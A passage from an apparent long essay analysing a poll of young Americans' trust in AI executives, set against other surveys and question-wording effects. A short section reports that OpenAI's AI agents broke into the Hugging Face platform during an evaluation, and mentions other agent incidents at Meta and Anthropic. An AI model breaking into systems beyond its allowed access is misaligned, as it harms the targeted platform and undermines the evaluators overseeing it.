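Schuman and Presser also looked at more familiar subjects. When a no-opinion option was offered, typically about a fifth of the sample chose it, but the balance of opinion among the rest usually changed little. If 60% of people with an opinion favored a policy without the option, roughly 60% of the smaller group with an opinion still favored it with the option. There were exceptions, and obscure names are likely to produce more.

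Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) argued against always offering a "no opinion" option in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, which covers nine experiments in three surveys. Offering the option did not make the remaining answers better, for example more stable when researchers asked the same people again. It should have done so if it removed only empty answers. People with less education, people near the end of a long questionnaire and people making little effort were also more likely to choose the option. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that many who say "no opinion" do have one, and use the option to avoid the work of expressing it.

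Their argument fits questions on which most people have at least the beginnings of a view, such as whether to pay for an environmental program. It is weaker when the question is about a person they may not know. Someone who has never heard of Karp won't discover an opinion of him by thinking harder, although they may discover one of AI executives in general.

Verasight's June survey shows how popular such an option can be on an AI question. Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a particular model was safe, the US government or its developer, Anthropic. Although the question began "If you had to pick", 56% answered that they were not familiar enough with the situation, including 53% of those aged 18 to 29. On the next question, about disputes between the government and AI companies in general, only 22% of the youngest group were not sure, so most of those unfamiliar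 with the specific case still had a view on the general issue.

### What a third answer might have done to the CNBC results

Together, these findings give a rough estimate of how a "don't know this person" answer would have changed the poll. The table below assumes that young adults know each leader about as well as the people in the other polls did, and that everyone without an opinion would have chosen the new answer. The fourth column shows the result if these people had originally split between "trust" and "don't trust" in the same proportions as everyone else, as Schuman and Presser usually found. The last column shows the result if they had all chosen "don't trust".

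| Leader | Unfamiliar or no opinion (%) | Reported distrust share (%) | New distrust share if they had split like everyone else (%) | New distrust share if they had all ticked "don't trust" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2 (Verasight) | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 18 (Tech Oversight Project, December 2025) | 71 | 58 | 53 |
| Sundar Pichai | 28 (Tech Oversight Project, June 2025) | 74 | 53 | 46 |
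| Sam Altman | 31 (Verasight) | 69 | 48 | 38 |
| Jensen Huang | 45 (Verasight) | 71 to 74 | 39 to 41 | 26 to 29 |
| Dario Amodei | 50 (Verasight) | 76 | 38 | 26 |
| Peter Thiel | 55 (YouGov) | 79 | 36 | 24 |

Only Musk and Zuckerberg are still distrusted by a majority in both columns. For Altman, Huang, Amodei and Thiel, the majority disappears in both. The headline finding, that a majority distrusts every leader, therefore probably depends on the survey not offering a third answer.

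But distrust would still have been more common than trust for nearly all seven leaders. If people who didn't know Amodei had split like everyone else, his figures would be 38% distrust and 12% trust. In the extreme case in the last column, Amodei would have 26% distrust and 24% trust, and Thiel would have 24% and 21%. Huang is the only one who might have more trust than distrust, with 29% trust and 26% distrust if his reported distrust share was really 71%. These margins are small and the inputs are rough, so the extreme case amounts to a tie for all three men.

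Amodei's results look worse if young adults know him better than other adults do. Suppose only 40% of them don't know him, close to the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who hadn't heard of Claude. His distrust share would then be 46% in the fourth column and 36% in the last column, where his trust share would be 24%.

The order of the leaders also changes. Musk's distrust share is 6 points lower than Amodei's in the published results but at least 30 points higher in the last two columns. A leader's trust share can't be much higher than the share of people who know who the leader is, unless many people trust leaders they don't know. Among the leaders with recognition figures, those who are better known tend to have higher trust shares. Thiel and Amodei are the least known of the seven and have the lowest trust shares. Unfamiliarity alone could produce that pattern, but so could their reputations.

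### Withholding trust from a stranger

Even so, "don't trust" is an accurate and sensible answer from someone who knows nothing about a leader such as Amodei, because trust normally needs some grounds. Someone can refuse to lend a stranger their car without evidence of past thefts. The leaders of AI companies also have a great deal of power over a technology that may affect everybody's work, and few young adults had any say in giving them that power.

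The figures also suggest that people who didn't know Amodei leaned heavily towards "don't trust". If half of young adults had never heard of him and had split evenly, they alone would have given him a trust share of 25%, which is more than the 24% he got from everybody. Suppose instead that those who did know him trusted him at the same rate as Altman, 31%. Then only about one in six of the others can have ticked "trust". On a forced choice, that is a strong lean. (On a list, it might reflect nothing more than people skipping a name they didn't recognize.)

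Such a lean would fit what Americans say about the industry when a survey lets them answer that they aren't sure. In Verasight's June survey, 53% of people aged 18 to 29 thought that the regulations AI companies propose are primarily designed to benefit the companies, 10% thought they were primarily designed to protect the public, and 24% said they weren't sure or didn't have enough information. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) similarly reports that 71% of all adults say the big technology companies have too much power. That figure comes from a YouGov survey for the Little Tech Association, whose members include smaller technology companies with an interest in the result.

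Amodei seems to accept this explanation. In an August social media post quoted by Common Dreams, he wrote that ordinary people "don't trust companies, governments, or the tech industry". He said the causes go back decades, and that AI is only the latest case. If he is right, many of the young adults who ticked "don't trust" next to his name would have done the same for anyone described as an AI CEO.

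The reply works better for the poll as a whole than for the individual scores. It supports the claim that most young adults aren't willing to take AI executives on trust, but not the claim that 76% have considered Amodei's record and judged it poor. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Trust, Distrust, and In Between* (2004) that not trusting someone is different from distrusting them, since a person can also be undecided. A two-way question groups undecided people with those who distrust.

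People who do know a leader can also fall between trust and distrust. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* measured Americans' trust in AI itself on four levels. In May 2026, 36% didn't trust it at all, and about 27% trusted it a little. If the only choices had been "trust" and "don't trust", that 27% would have had to pick one, and the "don't trust" share could have been anywhere from 36% to about 63%.

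A young adult who doesn't know Amodei might come to trust or distrust him after learning more about him. Somebody who has watched Musk or Zuckerberg for ten years and ticked "don't trust" probably won't change that answer because of another interview.

Generation Lab could find out how much the lack of a third option matters by repeating the question and offering one to a random half of the respondents. With 1,088 people, each half would have 544 and a simple margin of error of about 4 points. That is precise enough to tell whether the share who say they don't trust Amodei falls from 76% to about 38% or hardly changes.

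## Why did some leaders score worse than others?

No press report on the CNBC poll gives the respondents' own reasons, and Generation Lab may not have asked for any. TechRadar attributes the distrust to fears about careers, but those fears concern AI in general and could lower all nine leaders' scores equally. The same is true of most complaints Americans make about the industry. In *The AI Trust Report*, Laughlin (2026) reports that 39% of adults associated US AI companies with misinformation, 38% with threats to jobs and 30% with mass surveillance. These concerns don't explain why the share of respondents who trusted each leader ranged from 35% for Satya Nadella to 19% for Alex Karp. Between them, in descending order, were Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai, Amodei and Thiel.

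Any explanation of that order is therefore a hypothesis, and the two lowest scores are the least useful for testing it. Karp and Thiel lead a controversial company, have links to the political right and sell nothing to ordinary consumers, so almost any theory would put them last. The other seven leaders are better tests because the theories would rank them differently.

### Palantir's work for governments

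During Donald Trump's first term, Palantir declined to work directly with the deportation branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), citing the risk of human rights violations. But in April 2025 ICE gave Palantir a $30 million no-bid contract to build Immigration OS, according to *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The software helps the agency choose whom to arrest, deport people faster and track who leaves the country voluntarily. A renewal in September brought the total to about $60 million.

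Karp had said in 2015 that Trump's deportation plans made "no sense", but he now defended the president's immigration policies. Thirteen former employees publicly accused Palantir's leaders of helping to normalize authoritarianism. In Documented's *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (2025), an adviser at an immigrant-rights group describes a growing number of protests against the company and its leaders.

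Palantir also works on Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to identify targets. Dardari (2026) writes in *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend*, an essay for the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, that US forces used Maven on the first day of the war against Iran in February 2026. Palantir's work for Israel during the war in Gaza is a third source of anger. Karp has said that support for Israel matters more to him than his disagreements with Republicans.

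In a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Palantir (2026) defended its immigration work. It said its ICE tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and does not pick out neighborhoods for raids. It denied building a master database of citizens or tracking protesters, and said its software logs every action so that investigators can trace misuse. It also argued that a company can protect human rights better by working with such agencies than by avoiding them. EFF replied that many people ICE had detained had no criminal record, and often no final removal order, and that Palantir had not properly addressed what this implied about its tools.

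If young adults had these controversies in mind, the two Palantir leaders' low scores make sense, but Amodei's is hard to explain. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic infuriated the Trump administration earlier in the year by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Someone who distrusts Thiel because of Palantir's government work should trust Amodei considerably more, yet the gap between them was only 3 points, small enough to be sampling error. Either few respondents knew what the two companies had done, or it didn't matter much to them.

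Young people may also object less to military work in general than the coverage of Palantir suggests. In April 2026 the company posted 22 statements from a book that Karp co-wrote, and YouGov asked Americans about them without mentioning Palantir. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) shows that 51% of people aged 18 to 29 agreed that Silicon Valley's engineers have an obligation to take part in national defense, while 18% disagreed. The group had only 277 people, and someone can accept such a duty and still oppose AI targeting. But if Palantir's conduct did reduce trust in Karp, deportations and Gaza may have contributed more than defense work in general.

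### Politics

Younger voters lean left, according to Axios, though many are not attached to the Democrats. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 72% of people aged 18 to 29 said Trump's policies had made their finances worse, while 58% said the same about congressional Republicans and 25% about congressional Democrats. In Generation Lab's other August poll, however, more young people trusted neither party on the cost of living than trusted the Democrats.

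Several of the nine leaders have visible political ties. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting project, in early 2025. Zuckerberg and Altman attended a White House dinner for technology leaders that September. Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026) reports that Karp gave money to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group, and to Trump's White House ballroom project. It also reports that in a November interview Karp called himself a lifelong Democrat who donates equally to both parties, and agreed that the deportations had gone too far. Those remarks came three months after the survey, so they cannot have affected his score.

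Musk came third and Amodei seventh, so hostility to Trump does not explain the ranking. It would have put Musk near the bottom and Amodei near the top.

But political ties can also win trust. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (2025) found that 73% of Republicans viewed Musk favorably, compared with 12% of Democrats. Among Republicans under 30, 47% viewed him unfavorably, so at most 53% viewed him favorably. If 40% of young adults lean Republican, and 53% of them and 12% of the rest trust Musk, his trust share would be about 28%, close to the actual 30%.

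Young Republicans may therefore account for most of Musk's support. They could have supported Karp for similar reasons, but probably fewer of them know who he is. CNBC could test this by publishing the percentage of respondents in each party who trust each leader.

### Older ratings of Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Pichai

In the Pew survey, from January and February 2025, 67% of adults under 30 had an unfavorable view of Musk and 70% had an unfavorable view of Zuckerberg. In the CNBC poll a year and a half later, 70% of respondents distrusted Musk and 71% distrusted Zuckerberg. Many respondents may have applied their existing opinion of each man to the question about AI.

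The Pew figures also help explain why Musk's distrust share was 23 points above his unfavorable rating in Verasight's April 2026 poll. Age and the answer options could account for most of the gap. Unlike Verasight, Pew did not offer a neutral answer, and it found that 54% of all adults and 67% of those under 30 viewed Musk unfavorably. The figure for young people is within 3 points of the CNBC result, though the close match is partly luck because the polls took place at different times.

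| Poll | Respondents | Answers other than favorable or unfavorable | Unfavorable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | 5,086 adults | Never heard of | Musk 54, Zuckerberg about 67 |
| Tech Oversight Project, June 2025 | 541 registered voters | Not sure | Zuckerberg 74, Pichai 55, Altman 50 |
| Tech Oversight Project, December 2025 | 1,800 registered voters | Don't know or no opinion | Zuckerberg 49, Altman 30 |
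| Verasight, April 2026 | 2,000 adults | Neither; not familiar | Musk 47, Altman 28, Amodei 13, Huang 12 |

Public Policy Polling's June 2025 survey for the Tech Oversight Project is less useful for comparison with young adults because only a third of its respondents were under 46. Among people who had an opinion, 83% viewed Zuckerberg unfavorably, compared with 78% for Altman and 76% for Pichai. Young adults in the CNBC poll, however, trusted Zuckerberg slightly more than Pichai.

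The sponsor's advocacy is more visible in how it presented the results than in the ratings questions. Tech Oversight (2025) announced that Americans "overwhelmingly disapprove" of the executives, although 44% viewed Apple's Tim Cook unfavorably and 31% favorably. After the ratings, the pollster asked a question that listed ways companies had courted Trump, including Zuckerberg's new wardrobe and his appearances on far-right podcasts. Because of this order, the question can't have influenced the ratings. 70% said the executives were only trying to please Trump, and 17% said they really believed in what they were doing. The wording invited the first answer, but the result suggests that political ties could also reduce trust if people see them as opportunism.

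### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. A few weeks later, Altman had the second-highest trust share of the nine leaders in the survey.

The incident may still have hurt him. Without an earlier round of the poll, nobody can tell whether his trust share was several points higher before July. A loss of 5 points would have been enough to drop him from first place. OpenAI's response may have helped him, though. TechSpot reports that the company slowed the release of its Astra model because of the model's hacking abilities, and some respondents may have considered that responsible. Many probably hadn't heard about the incident.

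TechSpot also mentions recent incidents involving AI agents at Meta and Anthropic. The leaders of the three companies had trust shares of 31%, 29% and 24%, so such an incident does little to predict a leader's place in the ranking.

### Familiar products

Many young people use Microsoft products and ChatGPT in their daily lives, but few have ever used a Palantir product. That could explain why Nadella and Altman came first and second and the Palantir leaders came last. To test this idea, the table compares usage and net trust for the six leaders whose companies make well-known AI tools. The usage figures come from Verasight's June survey, and the net trust figures from Morning Consult's tracking of all adults in March and April 2026.

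| Leader | Trust share in the CNBC poll (%) | AI tool | Used in past 30 days, ages 18 to 29 (%) | Net trust in AI brand, all adults (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | 35 | Copilot | 19 | 21 |
| Sam Altman | 31 | ChatGPT | 53 | 9 (OpenAI) |
| Elon Musk | 30 | Grok | 13 | slightly below 0 (xAI) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 29 | Meta AI | 12 | 8 |
| Sundar Pichai | 26 | Gemini | 55 | 23 |
| Dario Amodei | 24 | Claude | 13 | 8 (Anthropic) |

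Use of a company's AI tool barely predicts trust in its leader. The clearest example is Pichai, who came fifth of these six even though Gemini had the most young users and the highest net trust. Among people who know it, Musk's AI brand is one of the most distrusted that Morning Consult tracks, but he came third. Many respondents may not connect a product with the person who runs the company. Musk and Zuckerberg are famous in their own right, whereas people can use Google every day without ever seeing Pichai's name.

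Nadella's lead over Pichai is harder to explain. Both run old, large companies that almost everyone knows, and neither is as famous as Musk. Sherwood News (2026) reports that Microsoft and Alphabet both received a "very good" score in a 2026 ranking of company reputations. Yet Nadella's trust share was 9 points higher, too wide a gap for sampling error to explain. TechSpot mentions criticism of Google for AI summaries that draw readers away from websites. This could have hurt Pichai, but none of these polls shows whether young adults hold the summaries against him. Microsoft may also benefit from being the least controversial name on the list.

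### The puzzle of Amodei

Amodei's score looks even stranger next to that ranking, the Axios Harris Poll 100. Anthropic, which The Washington Times (2026) says was new to the list in 2026, came 15th, while OpenAI came 68th. Among young adults in the CNBC poll, however, the share who trusted Altman was 7 points higher than the share who trusted Amodei, again more than sampling error can easily explain.

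Politics should also have helped Amodei. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, while Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between the parties. Left-leaning young adults who know both companies should therefore prefer Anthropic.

The way the Harris Poll collects its ratings, described by Axios (2026), may explain much of the contrast. In December 2025 the pollsters asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst, and used the answers to find the 100 most visible companies. In February and March 2026 they asked 18,523 other people which of the 100 they knew. Each person then rated three companies they were very or somewhat familiar with, on seven aspects of reputation, which gave about 325 ratings per company.

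People who had never heard of Anthropic therefore had no effect on its score, whereas those who had never heard of Amodei apparently counted toward his distrust share in the CNBC poll. Many adults are unfamiliar with Anthropic. In Morning Consult's tracking, 73% had no opinion on whether to trust it, compared with 44% for OpenAI.

The people who know Anthropic also differ from the general public. Alvarez and colleagues found that awareness of the company was 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with no more than a high school education, and 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. The Harris Poll weights each company's ratings to represent the adult population, but weighting can't correct for the fact that the people giving the ratings follow AI news.

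Huang fits the same pattern. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) places Nvidia fourth, but more than 70% of young adults in the CNBC poll didn't trust Huang. Altman and Musk scored better than Huang and Amodei in that poll, but Verasight's April poll suggests that people who know Huang and Amodei like them better than the CNBC ranking implies. Among adults with a favorable or unfavorable opinion, 40% viewed Huang unfavorably, compared with 52% for Amodei, 58% for Musk and 61% for Altman.

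Low name recognition could explain the gap between Altman's and Amodei's trust scores, depending on how many people tick "trust" for a leader they don't know. In Verasight's poll of all adults, 69% knew who Altman is and 50% knew who Amodei is. If the same is true of young adults, and 5% of those who don't know a leader tick "trust" anyway, then the published trust shares imply that each man is trusted by 43% of the people who know him. If 20% of those who don't know a leader tick "trust", the figures become 36% for Altman and 28% for Amodei, and the gap remains.

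So name recognition can explain the whole gap, but only if very few people trust a name they don't recognize. Even then the two men are roughly tied, though Anthropic's better reputation suggests Amodei should be ahead. This may be partly because people can admire a company without trusting its chief executive. The Harris score also covers a company's business prospects and relevance, not just trust and character, and it comes from adults of all ages.

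Amodei's public warnings about job losses are another possible reason. He has said repeatedly that AI could eliminate many entry-level office jobs, which many respondents have or want. Axios argues that such predictions by AI executives are feeding public apprehension, but it offers no figures on Amodei or any other individual. The warnings could lower or raise trust in him, since some people may conclude that he is knowingly building something harmful and others may credit him for honesty.

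In Verasight's poll, adults who knew of Amodei were almost evenly divided on him, so the warnings probably didn't badly damage his reputation. Young people looking for their first job might still react more harshly than other adults, but Verasight's page on Amodei doesn't break the ratings down by age.

### Which explanations fit the order

Name recognition fits the trust rankings best, but it doesn't explain the top of the list. Among the seven leaders with recognition figures, better-known leaders tended to be more trusted, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 (1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship). Among the six leaders in the product table, the rank correlation between use of a leader's AI tool and trust in that leader is only about 0.2. With seven names, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 or higher about one time in twenty, and the recognition figures come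 from different polls. They also leave out Nadella, who came first and is probably much less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg.

Politics and company conduct can each explain some scores. Musk's support among Republicans plausibly keeps the share of respondents who trust him near 30%, and Palantir's record plausibly lowers trust in Karp and Thiel. But neither explains Amodei's score or the difference between Nadella's and Pichai's.

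The published figures cannot show how much of Karp's low score comes from deportations, his political ties or people not knowing him. Generation Lab could find out by asking respondents whether they had heard of him. People who have heard of Karp should trust him less than people who haven't if Palantir's conduct is the main reason for his score, and more if the main reason is that few people know him.

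## Is the distrust particular to the young, or to AI?

The CNBC poll left out everyone over 34, and no press report mentions a question about business leaders outside AI. So the poll can't show whether older adults trust AI leaders more than young adults do, or whether young adults trust other business leaders more than those in AI. Other polls suggest that most Americans, whatever their age, have little trust in AI companies, but that young adults have turned against AI faster than older adults since 2024. A wider distrust of powerful institutions explains some of this, though probably not all.

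### Trust in businesses that use AI

Gallup and Bentley University run the annual survey whose question is closest to CNBC's. Respondents answer "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" with a lot, some, not much or not at all (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults from May 4 to 11, 2026, three months before the CNBC poll. The table combines figures from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025).

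| Answer | Group | 2023 (%) | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses a lot or some | Ages 18 to 29 | no figure | 30 | 20 |
| Trust businesses a lot or some | All adults | 21 | 31 | 27 |
| Do not trust businesses at all | Ages 18 to 29 | no figure | 29 | 41 |
| AI does more harm than good | Ages 18 to 29 | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| AI does more harm than good | All adults | 40 | 31 | 39 |

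In 2025, young adults trusted businesses on AI about as much as everyone else did, but in 2026 they trusted them noticeably less. People under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults, so the 2026 figures imply that about 29% of people aged 30 and over trusted businesses on AI, 9 points higher than among the young.

Gallup doesn't say how many respondents were under 30. If the share was 14%, as in a Pew survey from February 2026, and the design effect was 1.8, the margin of error on the change between the two years would be about 8 points. The 10-point fall is larger than that, so it was probably real.

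The share of young adults with no trust at all also rose, by 12 points, while the share who chose "not much" fell from about 41% to 38%. Presumably some people moved from "some" to "not much" and others from "not much" to no trust at all, so these figures don't mean that a tenth of young adults went straight from trust to none.

79% of young adults didn't trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which Bentley University calls the highest share of any age group. CNBC's distrust shares for the nine leaders ranged from 65% to 81%. Everybody knows what a business is, so unfamiliar names can't have inflated the 79%. This makes it more plausible that many CNBC respondents who chose "don't trust" for a leader they didn't know, such as Amodei, were expressing a real attitude toward his industry. The two results are only loosely comparable, however, because "businesses" includes banks and supermarkets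 that use AI, and the 79% includes people who trust businesses "not much" and may be only mildly doubtful.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23. Asked how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 59% said not too much or none, 25% said some, and 8% said quite a bit or a great deal. Only 6% chose "not sure", so many people who can't place Huang or Amodei must still have an opinion of the industry.

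Gottfried and colleagues give no age breakdown for this question, but the young can't account for the result alone. Even if every adult under 30 had lacked confidence in the companies, about half of older adults would have had to lack it too for the total to reach 59%. That total had hardly changed since August 2024. The parties had been about equal two years earlier, but now 65% of Democrats lacked confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans.

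### Young adults used to worry less

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. For the latest round, it surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited, taken from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

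| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30 to 49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50 to 64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Every age group became much more worried between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known. After that, older adults' concern leveled off or fell, while young adults' concern kept rising. In 2024, people under 30 were the least concerned, 20 points below people aged 65 and over. By 2026, they were 4 points below that group and more concerned than people aged 50 to 64.

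Concern in the youngest group rose by 16 points in two years, and the arrival of new 18-year-olds can't explain the rise. Only about a sixth of the group is replaced in that time, so almost all of the newcomers would have to be worried and almost none of the people they replaced could have been. Many individuals must have changed their minds. One CNBC poll could not support TechRadar's claim that young people "increasingly" distrust AI, but other surveys give it some backing, at least for concern about AI and for trust in businesses that use it.

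Young adults do stand out in expecting future harm from AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, 48% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Part of that gap exists because more of the oldest group were unsure (21%, compared with 8% of the youngest). Excluding people who were unsure shrinks the gap from 13 points to about 8. The age groups barely differed on the speed of AI development, with between 61% and 65% of each saying AI was advancing too quickly.

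The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found a wider age gap when it surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) shows that 47% of those under 30 expected AI to harm the country over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Only 213 respondents were under 30, but sampling error would not easily produce a 17-point gap.

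The age groups differed most on the environment, with 67% of the youngest group and 35% of the oldest saying AI would be bad for it. The gap was 22 points for education, 20 for the accuracy of online news and only 8 for privacy, which worried people of every age. In an earlier round in February and March, more young adults expected AI to help medical research (43%) than to harm it (25%), though older people were even more hopeful. So young adults don't expect AI to be bad for everything, and some of their extra pessimism may come from already caring more about the environment.

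In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country was 53% in the February–March round and 47% in the summer. With so few respondents, the drop may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that young adults' pessimism has kept growing as it did in the Pew figures.

From February 24 to March 4, 2026, Gallup asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 how they felt about AI, in a survey for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, an investor in education companies. *Gen Z Americans Grow More Skeptical and Angry About AI, Survey Finds* (Pan, 2026) reports that the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year. The share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt angry rose by 9 points to 31%. Anxiety barely changed, at 42%.

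Gallup's sample includes schoolchildren and has no older group for comparison. But the results suggest that the change was mostly a loss of earlier enthusiasm, together with new anger. Anger, unlike anxiety, usually has a target, and the people in charge of AI are an obvious one, but Gallup's published results don't show whom respondents were angry with.

### Distrust of other institutions

Young adults might give a poor rating to anyone powerful. Generation Lab's chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, interpreted the firm's other August poll, for Axios, in roughly this way. "They're kind of thumbs-down on everything," he told Talev, listing the president, the economy and both political parties. He added that AI is an easy, faceless thing to blame.

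That poll gives him some support. More respondents trusted neither party on the cost of living than trusted either one, and two-thirds disapproved of how Trump was doing his job. Only 47% had a positive or neutral view of capitalism, compared with 68% for socialism, which could lead them to distrust any group of billionaires and chief executives.

The Harvard Youth Poll has followed political attitudes among young Americans since 2000 and now covers people aged 18 to 29. It uses a probability sample, so it is also a check on Generation Lab's method. In the spring of 2026, Harvard IOP asked 2,018 people in that age group how often they trusted five institutions to do the right thing.

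| Institution | All or most of the time (%) | Some of the time (%) | Never (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military | 39 | 34 | 22 |
| Supreme Court | 28 | 43 | 24 |
| The president | 19 | 31 | 45 |
| Congress | 16 | 52 | 27 |
| Federal government | 15 | 50 | 30 |

Bangor Daily News (2026) reports that the 15% for the federal government was the lowest in the poll's 26 years. The share who strongly agreed that elected officials seem to act for selfish reasons rose from 26% in 2017 to 39%.

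The nine AI leaders' trust shares in the CNBC poll ran from 19% to 35%, but they can't be compared directly with the figures in this table, because CNBC's question was two-way and the table's also offered "some of the time" as an answer. Taken at face value, the leaders' shares would put Karp level with the president and Nadella between the Supreme Court and the military. Half of young adults trusted Congress "some of the time", so on a two-way question its trust share could have been anywhere from 16% to 68%. The AI leaders may be about as distrusted as Congress or considerably more so.

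Harvard's fall 2025 poll of 2,040 people, conducted from November 3 to 7, asked whether health insurance CEOs were a strength of America or a threat to it (Harvard IOP, 2025). Of the respondents, 49% called them a threat, 9% a strength and 36% neither. Young adults can clearly be hostile to business leaders who have nothing to do with AI. But health insurers are especially likely to attract hostility, since people deal with them when they are ill and may blame them for a refused claim. The poll didn't cover the heads of car makers or supermarkets, who might have been rated more favorably.

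The same respondents were little more positive about politics and the press. Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) reports that half saw the mainstream media as a threat. When the pollsters asked for one word to describe each party, 40% chose a negative word for both. The most common negative word was "weak" for the Democrats and "corrupt" for the Republicans.

The latest Harvard poll, conducted from September 30 to October 7, 2026, found no recovery. Peck and Talev (2026) report in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* that only 9% of its 2,024 respondents thought the country was headed in the right direction. In the same poll, 68% saw the power of large corporations as a serious threat to their long-term financial security, slightly more than the 64% who said the same of AI replacing jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm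 Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). Someone who fears large corporations has a reason apart from AI to distrust the head of Microsoft or Google.

Betsy Fischer Martin, one of the Harvard poll's directors, thinks these attitudes go back to childhood. She told Boles (2026), in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, that people now aged 18 to 29 grew up amid polarization, distrust of institutions and COVID-19, and that "this is all they've known". John Della Volpe, who directs the polling, sees a common worry about corruption and concentrated power behind youth protests in several countries. Both explanations fit AI well, since a handful of companies control the leading models, but they are the directors' interpretations. The poll includes nobody over 29, so it can't show that the young trust institutions less than their parents do.

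The Harvard poll may also underrepresent young conservatives. *America, meet your alienated youth* (Lichtenberg, 2025) points out that the poll overestimated support for the Democratic candidate in 2020 and 2024. Because Democrats are now more skeptical of AI companies than Republicans are, a similar tilt could exaggerate hostility to business. Harvard's weighting for party and for the 2024 vote should remove much of this tilt.

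### Whom young adults do trust

Young adults' distrust does not extend to doctors and scientists, so they are not simply rating everything badly. In the fall 2025 poll, Harvard IOP asked how much confidence they had in various people and groups to give reliable medical advice about vaccines, using a four-step scale much like the one that Gallup and Bentley University use.

Among respondents, 79% had confidence in their own doctor and 76% in scientists and researchers. Even for pharmaceutical companies, which profit from vaccines, the figure was 43%. That is about twice the 20% who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in May 2026, and well above the 30% who did a year earlier. Only 14% had confidence in the influencers and podcasters they listened to. On the question about strengths and threats, 50% called colleges a strength and 15% called them a threat.

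Young adults therefore distinguish between institutions, and they can trust a company with something to gain. They may trust drug companies because rules require testing a vaccine before selling it, or because people have been getting vaccinated without harm for decades. AI companies have a much shorter record. The comparison doesn't show how much each reason matters, and vaccine advice is a narrower subject than the responsible use of a technology.

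The timing also hints that some of the distrust is particular to AI. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, Trump's approval among people aged 18 to 29 fell from 31% to 25% in the Harvard polls. Approval of Republicans in Congress fell from 29% to 25%, while approval of Democrats in Congress rose from 23% to 26%. Over nearly the same period, young adults' trust in businesses on AI fell from 30% to 20%. A general loss of trust would probably have lowered approval of both parties and not reduced trust on AI so much more. This is only a rough test, because approval of politicians differs from trust in businesses, but it agrees with the vaccine results.

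A reasonable guess is that young adults start with little faith in large companies or in the government that is supposed to supervise them, and that something about AI has lowered their trust further since 2024. Possible reasons include fear for their jobs and, judging by the Annenberg results, concern about the environment, misinformation and AI's effect on education.

### Using AI without trusting the people behind it

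Falling trust hasn't kept young adults away from AI. Polls disagree on how many use it, mainly because they define use differently.

| Poll | Ages | Kind of use | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard IOP, November 2025 | 18 to 29 | Regularly use generative AI | 35 |
| Pew, February 2026 | 18 to 29 | Ever use a chatbot | 66 |
| Pew, February 2026 | 18 to 29 | Use a chatbot daily | 31 |
| Gallup for Walton, February–March 2026 | 14 to 29 | Use AI at least weekly | 51 |
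| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 18 to 29 | Used or interacted with AI in the past month | 85 |
| Axios and Generation Lab, July–August 2026 | 18 to 34 | Used ChatGPT in the past month | 61 |

In the Axios poll, 48% had also used Gemini in the past month and 20% had used Claude. But growth may be slowing, since weekly use in the Gallup study rose by only 4 points in a year, according to the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026).

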